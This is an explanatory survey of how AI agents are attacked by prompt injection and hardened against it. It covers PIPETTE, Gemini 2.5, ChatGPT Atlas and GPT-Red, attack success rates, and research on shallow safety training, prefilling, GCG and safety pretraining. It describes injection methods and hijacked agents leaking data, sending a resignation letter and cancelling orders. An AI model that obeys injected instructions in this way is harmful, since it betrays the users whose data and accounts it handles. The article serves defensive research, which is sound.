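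PIPETTE's training adds two things. The agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual tokens. For each token the agent produces, the software asks how likely that token would have been if somebody had pointed out the injection and told the agent to ignore it, and how likely if somebody had told the agent to obey it:

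$$r_{\text{token}} = \log \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

Suppose a token that begins a payment to the attacker has a probability of 0.01 under the first instruction and 0.5 under the second. Its score is about −3.9, and training makes it less likely. A token that continues the user's task might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of about +1.1. In practice, the method subtracts the batch's average score, limits extreme values and gives the result a small weight relative to the reward for the whole task. The extra instructions are used only during training, when the developer knows exactly where the injection is.

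With all of this in place, Qwen3 4B completed 63 of 97 clean tasks, compared with 60 before hardening and 58 with the crude reward alone. The differences are small, but there was no sign of the usual drop in task completion. Llama completed 41.2%, about the same as before hardening.

Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. The next table shows how the complete method performed against adaptive attacks on the same 40 hard tasks, with around 250 attempts at each. The existing defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was already trained to resist injections, so its entry in the first column isn't strictly "undefended".

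| Model | Before hardening: TAP / search | Existing defence: TAP / search | PIPETTE: TAP / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% / 17.5% | 2.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40% / 70% | 15% / 30% | 2.5% / 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50% / 92.5% | – | 5% / 10% |

After hardening, the larger Qwen model finished the user's task in 87.5% to 90% of cases when it was under attack, down from 97.5%. It did nearly as well as before on clean tasks.

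PIPETTE's 5% on Qwen3.6 27B and SecPO's 8.8% don't show which defence is stronger, even though both figures come from an evolutionary search on AgentDojo. The two tests used different tasks and different attackers. A model with only 4 billion weights attacked PIPETTE, with 248 attempts at each task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, had 800 attempts at each task against SecPO.

PIPETTE also relies on a fixed collection of attacks, which it gathers from the undefended model and trains on once. He and colleagues point out that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model, and they leave further rounds to later work. The adaptive tests of SecPO and PIPETTE used only automated attackers, but people outdid the automated search in the 2025 retest.

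## Gemini 2.5: hardening before release

SecPO and PIPETTE were research projects on models that were already public. By then, Google DeepMind had trained a commercial model family, Gemini 2.5, against prompt injection before releasing it. The developers describe the work in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025).

### The email that asks for secrets

In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from an attacker. The email contains instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker's address. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, counts the attack as successful if Gemini follows those instructions and discloses the information, and as failed if Gemini gives a simple summary, as the user asked.

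The leak is possible because the agent can see private data, read text written by strangers and send messages. Many useful assistants need all three abilities, so developers often can't remove one. The user doesn't have to click on anything or make a mistake.

Finding a successful injection by hand is slow because a person has to write one, submit it, read the response and try again. Google DeepMind therefore automated the search. In one of its methods, an attack program proposes injections and the target model returns a score for how likely each one is to succeed. The score is useful even when every attempt fails. If one wording has a 0.1% chance of causing the leak and another has a 2% chance, a person would probably see the same harmless summary both times, but the program can use the scores to identify the second as the better starting point.

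Attackers who see only Gemini's replies don't get that score, so in this respect the test is harsher than many real attacks. The developers also adapted TAP, which relies on invented situations and role-play.

### Building the training data

The developers made the training data in three steps:

1. They created varied scenarios in which Gemini uses a tool on the user's behalf and reads text from an outsider.
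2. They ran strong automated attacks to produce injections for those scenarios.
3. They paired each attacked input with a corrected response, in which Gemini carries out the user's request and ignores the injection.

The variety in the first step is meant to prevent shortcuts. If every training attack asked for a passport number, the model might learn to protect passport numbers but still reveal a password. The automated attacks in the second step expose the model to wordings that work, unlike StruQ's randomly pasted instructions.

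The corrected responses keep the model from learning to refuse every suspicious email. If it did, an attacker could block a user's messages just by adding a command to them.

The training scenarios included an email tool, but the developers kept a calendar tool out of them. This let them check whether Gemini had learned a general rule about instructions from outsiders or only how to handle hostile emails.

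### What changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

| Test of the hardened model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Old attacks, reused without adapting them | 18%, down from 92% |
| Average over the before-and-after comparison | about 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0 |
| One attack in a scenario outside the training data | 94.6% |
| Hardened model with a warning in its prompt | 6.2% |

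An average fall of 47 points is a large improvement, but an average can hide a complete failure. If one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6% and another's stayed the same, the average fall would also be 47 points, and an attacker would use the second attack. The 94.6% result shows that this is a practical concern. What Gemini 2.5 learned from its training scenarios did not reliably generalize to others.

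That is a serious weakness in a general-purpose assistant, because companies connect such models to their own software after release, and the original developer can't include every tool in training. Howe and colleagues' classifiers were similarly weak against attacks in unfamiliar positions.

The improvement looks much larger when measured with the old attacks, whose success rate fell by 74 points. These attacks were static by then, so the developers had to run their attack programs again on the new model. A developer who had tested only with the old attacks might have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. The 74-point and 47-point falls may not cover the same mix of attacks, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much the old attacks overstated the improvement. The retest of academic defences five months later found the same problem in a more extreme form.

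### How much of the improvement came from the training

Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison measures the combined effect of adversarial training and everything else that changed between the two versions.

The other changes could have made the model either safer or more vulnerable, so the adversarial training might account for more or less than the 47 points. A more capable model may be better at keeping track of who asked for what, but also at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Gemini 2.0 models resisted some kinds of injection better than Gemini 1.5 models had, but TAP's success rate, already very high against Gemini 1.5 Flash, was 16.2% higher against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

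A cleaner experiment would train two identical copies of Gemini 2.5, one on the attacked emails and the other on the same emails without the injections. Testing both copies against new attacks would then show how much the adversarial examples had contributed. It would not show when in development to do adversarial training, since both copies would get their extra training at the same stage.

The same difficulty affects the evidence on utility. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) states that the hardening had no significant impact on performance on normal tasks. This is plausible, because the corrected responses trained Gemini to finish the user's task, and SecPO later hardened two models without lowering their average scores. But showing that Gemini 2.5 does better than Gemini 2.0 on ordinary work would not be enough to confirm it. If other improvements had raised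 a score by ten points and the hardening had lowered it by two, the new model would still score eight points higher.

"No significant impact" could also be consistent with small losses on particular tasks. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in emails could become worse at legitimate tasks that depend on them, such as a user's request to "do what my manager asks in this message". A test of mathematics and general-knowledge questions would miss such losses.

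### Adding a warning, and other layers

The 6.2% figure comes from combining the hardened model with a warning in its prompt to watch for malicious instructions in the material it reads. A warning needs no further training, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes when a new attack appears. But prompt-based defences such as Spotlighting have done badly against adaptive attacks when used alone.

Adversarial training and the warning together did much better, with an attack success rate of 6.2%. The training may have made Gemini more likely to act on the warning, but we can't tell from the 6.2% figure alone how much each contributed. Whether 6.2% is low enough depends on what the agent can do. If an attacker sent one such email to each of 1,000 people whose assistants behaved as in the test, about 62 of them would lose private data, compared with 946 at a 94.6% success rate.

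Google did not rely on the model alone when it put Gemini 2.5 into its products. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five further defences:

- Classifiers look for injections in the content that Gemini reads.
- "Security thought reinforcement" adds reminders to the prompt to stick to the user's task, much like the warning in the test.
- Another safeguard cleans up formatting and removes suspicious web addresses, which an attacker could use to carry data out.
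- The system asks the user to confirm certain actions.
- Notifications tell users about attacks that Google has stopped.

User confirmation is the most useful addition in the email scenario because it can stop the leak even after the injection has fooled the model. But it depends on the user reading the requests, and people who approve dozens of routine actions a day tend to stop reading them. The classifiers need no attention from the user, but an attacker can search for a wording that gets past both the classifiers and the model.

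Google says the layers are meant to make attacks more difficult and expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. In its May 2025 statement, Google DeepMind acknowledged that no model is completely immune.

### What an attack costs

Producing an attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. There is no matching dollar figure for Gemini 2.5, so this doesn't show how much the hardening raised the price. Even if it made an attack 100 times as expensive, the cost would still be under $1,000, a small sum for a criminal who expected to steal something valuable.

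Most of the expense comes from queries, because the attack program has to query the target model each time it rewords the injection. A provider could look for accounts that send long runs of slightly different injections, but the attacker can develop the email on their own account, using made-up private data, and contact the victims only when it is ready. A $10 attack sent to 1,000 people costs one cent per target.

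Hardening a model against each attack email separately would therefore be a losing strategy, because the developer has to train and release a new version each time, while the attacker only has to run another search. The training is useful to the extent that it protects against wordings nobody has found yet.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

In April 2026, Google wrote that injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and described continuous work on both the models and the products around them.

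It is harder to tell how far the later models have improved, because much of Google's safety reporting on them concerns other dangers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of machine-learning research, and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory look at misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An assistant that emails a user's passport number to a stranger doesn't fit naturally under any of these headings. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the post-training data by broad type, such as instruction tuning and human preferences, so it doesn't show whether the data included injection attacks.

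The adversarial robustness section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological harm. The user is the adversary in those attacks, so the results can't extend the comparison between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

Outside evidence about newer models includes *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026 by the security company PromptArmor. It tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models.

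If that is right, the other benchmarks no longer contain attacks that work on Carbon, which would be a big change from Gemini 2.5. But those benchmarks could also be out of date. GPT-5 Mini's perfect score against static attacks turned out to mean little. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in showing that its attacks succeed where others fail.

Public contests avoid part of this problem because people can change tactics as they go. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*, reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

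Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which was trained partly on attacks from its public contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions and cautions against direct comparisons between models, because Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models. An attacker trained against one company's model may miss weaknesses in another's, so a low attack success rate against Gemini could partly reflect the attacker's lack of training against it.

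## ChatGPT Atlas: hardening after release

Developers can keep hardening an agent after release if they control the model behind it. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched on 21 October 2025. In the browser's agent mode, ChatGPT reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often on sites where the user is logged in. An attacker who takes control of the agent through an injection could therefore make it send emails, move money or delete files.

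### Launch and first attacks

People demonstrated working attacks within days. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes a web page that secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked a button. A user who later pasted the link could end up on a phishing site that steals login codes. Other researchers steered the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. By 30 October, Babu (2025), in *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, had also reported tainted memories and cloaking, in which a site shows AI agents a different page from the one people see.

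OpenAI had begun hardening Atlas before the launch. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said at the time that the company had done extensive red-teaming and had trained the model with rewards for ignoring malicious instructions, but he called prompt injection an unsolved problem. OpenAI had also worked on automated attackers before Atlas. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes training them by reinforcement learning and notes that such attackers often repeat known tricks. The October attacks show that the early hardening left gaps, but not how much it helped, because nobody has published tests of Atlas without it.

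### An attacker that can rehearse

Two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had given Atlas a newly adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Its own automated testing had found a new class of injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the attacker, itself a language model, works:

1. The attacker drafts an injection, such as the text of an email.
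2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it comes across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary.
5. It commits to a final version, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use strategies that succeed.

The record in step 3 is much more useful to the attacker than a bare "failed" because it includes the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning shows that the agent ignored an email because the sender was a stranger, the attacker can make the next draft look like a message from a colleague. If it shows that the agent believed the email but couldn't find the right button, the attacker can keep the story and add directions.

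OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the attacks it worries about take many steps, and their success or failure is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and has produced strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

OpenAI published a demonstration attack in which an email in the user's inbox contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead.

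### From successful attacks to patches

OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The records also reveal weaknesses outside the model, which OpenAI can fix by changing its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt or other safeguards. For the resignation email, one such safeguard would be making the agent ask the user before sending anything. OpenAI can also imitate tactics it sees real attackers use and put them through the same process.

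All Atlas users received the new model. CIOL's *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the updated agent flags suspicious instructions and asks the user what to do.

Readers can't tell from the December announcement how much the update helped. OpenAI gave no attack success rates for the old or new model, and no figures for the computing power used or the effect on ordinary tasks. A count of the attacks found would not have shown how much the update helped, because training on more attacks doesn't reliably make an agent more robust.

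### Staying ahead of outsiders

OpenAI expects its attacker to find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't see, and it knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power. A criminal could still succeed with a single attack that OpenAI has missed.

The security company LayerX got Atlas and several other AI browsers to bypass their guardrails, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. 文少 (2026) explains the trick in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞*. A web page presents a puzzle in the style of the video game BioShock, in which wrong answers score points. Once the agent has accepted that 2 + 2 = 5, the page sends it to collect hidden code elsewhere, and the agent ends up revealing the user's login details. LayerX reported the problem to the six affected developers between October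 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix its Claude extension for Chrome, but LayerX found that the patch didn't work.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that this was enough. Eriksen said that automated red-teaming can catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem, and that AI browsers need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. George Chalhoub of University College London likewise pointed to the blurred boundary between data and instructions.

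Adversarial training can make an agent better at telling whose instructions to follow, but it can't enforce a limit the way ordinary software can. OpenAI has since added a stricter option called Lockdown Mode. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mode switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research, so that an injection has fewer ways to carry data out. This removes most of what makes a browser agent useful. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI still had to patch Lockdown Mode in November 2026, after researchers used HTML pop-ups to access a user's entire chat history.

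### GPT-Red

During 2026, OpenAI also used automated attackers to harden models before release. It has trained every main model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from a series of these attackers, and in July it announced the strongest, *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections to train GPT-5.6.

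GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. The scenarios came from a copy of the public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), and GPT-Red had not trained on them. A year earlier, in the retest of published defences, people had done better than the automated search.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used the resulting attack on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red had only incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and software. This somewhat weakens the argument that OpenAI's inside knowledge will keep it ahead, since an outsider who can build a good copy of a product can practise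 on it too.

The hardening appears to have worked well against the attacks it covered. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the new model. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and says it checked for over-refusal. Training GPT-Red took a run on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GPT-Red* that the attacker was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages.

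However, the 0.05% figure covers only attacks by the user, so it is weak evidence about browser agents. The danger for Atlas is indirect injection, which Sol resisted less well.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives separate figures for indirect injections. The model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the earlier rate and a 19% chance at the later one. OpenAI had continued to train with the GPT-Red method, so a different kind of attacker might do better.

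The older tests had become too easy to show such a change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that Sol scored 100% on known injections delivered through connected apps, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%. OpenAI dropped the test for Astra.

Gray Swan, which ran the public contest, provides a check from outside. Its benchmark for OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic has also published Gray Swan results, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

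| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

Each company's newer model did better than its older one, but comparisons between companies are less reliable. The companies published their results separately and may have tested with different attacks and different safeguards switched on. OpenAI's results also come from static attacks.

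Attacks can be much more likely to succeed when the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. With the safeguards on, the rate with 200 attempts was 57.1%.

Anthropic also hardened its Chrome extension between an early research preview and a later launch. It tested the later version against an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the attacker's success rate as 1% and describes that as a meaningful risk. Part of the improvement came from better classifiers around the model rather than training. Opus 5 later had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent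 result, but it would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks.

### Agents that never log off

In late September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that work continuously and handle email, messages and recurring jobs. A dot may read hostile emails all day with nobody watching, so OpenAI ran 100 simulations to test this. In each, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker kept refining a single email using the dot's responses, and failed all 2,638 times. Even if those attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 900, which matters for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

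Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI responded by rewriting the rules for when a dot should stop and ask the user, then retested some of the scenarios. The remaining attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. OpenAI judged this acceptable and launched dots while still fixing known vulnerabilities.

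## Language models given safety training early or late

Outsiders can't control when OpenAI or Google hardens a commercial model, so the most direct evidence on timing comes from small language models that researchers pretrained themselves. Most of this evidence concerns general safety data, such as refusals and rewritten web pages, rather than adversarial training, and none of the researchers searched for attacks during pretraining. The results apply to adversarial training only if its effects last or wear off in the same way as those of other safety training, which is plausible but untested.

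### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Developers usually train models for safety in post-training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model 330 harmful instructions, and it began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer for it with "I apologize, but I cannot".

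The base model had read enough text to know that people who open with an apology rarely go on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. It only has to make the apology likely, and can leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$p(\text{harmful answer}) = p(\text{harmful opening}) \times p(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

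Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.45. If training reduces the first factor to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But an attacker who can supply the opening bypasses the first factor, and the second is still 0.9.

Attackers can do this by writing the first words of the answer themselves, which is called prefilling. They can prefill any model they run themselves, and some commercial services also allow it. The Llama chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. GCG exploits the same weakness indirectly by searching for a suffix that makes the model begin with something like "Sure, here is".

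Ordinary post-training does little to correct this. People writing example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. When training instead rewards the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

The content of the training therefore matters at least as much as its timing, and Qi and colleagues showed that further late training could fix much of the problem. They fine-tuned the finished chat model on 256 harmful requests, often with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. This is a simple form of adversarial training against prefilling. Afterwards, prefilling succeeded no more than 4.5% of the time, and GCG's success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's answers became only slightly worse. However,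 *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken them

Shallow training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful instructions the model followed rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer, where the earlier safety training had been concentrated.

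*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already reported that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can make a model less safe, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful ones. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school maths raised it to only 3.3%. The rate for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9% on the same three tasks.

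A penalty for changing the model's predictions at the start of an answer kept Llama at 3.2% or below on all three tasks. It did little harm to performance on two of them, but reduced maths accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers could impose this penalty, but not once it has published the weights. This is one reason to look for safety training that lasts even if the people fine-tuning the model don't cooperate.

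### Rewriting what the model reads

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built safety training into the pretraining data of a model with 1.7 billion weights. They used automatic classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote pages with middling scores, keeping the facts and explaining the dangers. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short moral lessons. The researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

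A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to select safer text. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the few most likely ones. SafeBeam instead keeps several continuations at once and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is more likely and continues with the most probable of the rest.

Every model then had the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, and looked about equally safe. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths:

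| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model less safe than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

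After maths fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that had the tags in its pretraining data, and about 30% of the time against the model that saw them only in post-training. That favours starting early, but timing was probably not the only difference between the models. The first saw far more tagged text, and it also seems to have had the rewritten pages, which the second lacked.

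### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strongest filter, a list of keywords, excluded 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions about biological threats.

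To test how long this effect would last, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still substantially resisted this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The team also applied two post-training defences to the unfiltered model, Circuit Breakers alone and Circuit Breakers combined with latent adversarial training. Both did about as well as filtering when the attacker could change only the prompt. But fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology quickly brought back the knowledge these defences had suppressed, while the filtered models still lacked it. This is strong evidence that an early measure can outlast late adversarial training, at least when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model.

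Filtering helped here but hurt in Maini and colleagues' experiment. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't supply the facts. A willingness to go along with harmful requests, by contrast, needs no special knowledge and can develop from almost any text. They also retested Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

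If they are right, filtering won't help much against prompt injection, which mostly misuses skills that an agent needs for its ordinary work.

Even for biology, filtering leaves a weakness that late training can partly fix. The filtered models could answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much less able to do this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

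### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used Maini and colleagues' data to study timing directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, which took 32 high-end AI chips about a week per model. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on material rated as safe, so the "never" model differs from an ordinary model in having seen only filtered data.

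The team tested each model straight after pretraining, again after post-training that included refusals, and again after fine-tuning on school maths. They also attacked the models with GCG. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
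| Under attack by GCG | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The timing of safety training made the clearest difference after the maths fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues put the best start under ordinary decoding at 20% to 60%, but earlier starts did best after this fine-tuning. A developer who expects other companies to fine-tune the model should probably start nearer 20% than 60%.

Delaying the safety data improved resistance to GCG's optimised jailbreaks only when the model also used SafeBeam, a narrower result than the paper's discussion suggests. The attack searched for suffixes that would make the model answer "Sure", and was apparently not designed to get around SafeBeam's filtering. An attacker who adapted to the filter might do better.

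Starting early didn't make the models noticeably less capable. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for the one never given the safety data. The largest gap was on trivia questions, where the 0% model scored 12.7% and the 60% model 5.8%, perhaps because the rewritten pages contained facts that the safe pages lacked. The earlier starters also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, but slightly more with SafeBeam.

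Sam and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. A model that has already learned some language and facts may connect the safety training to them, whereas one that gets safety training from the start may learn a cruder rule. Similarly, one of Gupta and colleagues' image classifiers did slightly better when the attacks began about halfway through training. SafeBeam, however, depends on the model predicting the warning tag accurately, so more training with the tag should help.

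### Earlier, or simply more?

A model that starts safety training earlier also sees more safety data. If the mixture stays the same once it begins, a model that starts at 0% trains on 600 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that the models did not become steadily safer as the amount of safety data rose. This is a good answer for ordinary decoding, where a model that started at 20% could beat one that started at 0% despite having seen a fifth less of the mixture. It doesn't work for most of the SafeBeam results, where the model with the most safety data was also the safest, so quantity explains the pattern as well as timing does.

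The results under ordinary decoding could also arise because safety data helps only up to a certain amount and does harm beyond it. Researchers could separate the effects of amount and timing by giving every model the same 120 billion tokens of safety data at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, but Sam and colleagues didn't do this. They also appear to have pretrained only one model for each combination of data and starting point. Their repeated tests mostly drew new answers from the same models, so chance during pretraining could still explain some of the smaller differences.

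### Both stages together

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a safety exercise at each stage. They doubted that cleaning the data was enough, because a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. To show this, they trained a model on a small invented world of drugs and side effects. The model was allowed to say that drug B causes heart failure, but was supposed to refuse to name a drug that causes it.

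Removing every sentence that went from a harmful effect to a drug didn't prevent this. The model could still reverse sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and prefilling produced the forbidden answer 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects cut attack success almost to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. O'Brien and colleagues found that thorough filtering can work, but it reduces accuracy on legitimate questions much more when the dangerous facts are closely connected to useful ones.

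Li and colleagues therefore taught the model to check what it was writing. They split pretraining documents into passages of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to add a note after each, marking the passage as safe or naming the kind of harm. They ended the text after an unsafe passage. They put the same notes into the example answers used in post-training. A model that starts on a harmful answer should write "unsafe" and stop, even if an attacker supplied the opening.

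They tried the notes at neither stage, at one stage, and at both, in models with 1.7 billion weights. All four models had ordinary safety examples in post-training. The figures show how often they complied with harmful requests, with GCG tested on two sets of requests:

| Where the notes appeared | GCG, first set | GCG, second set | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
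| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

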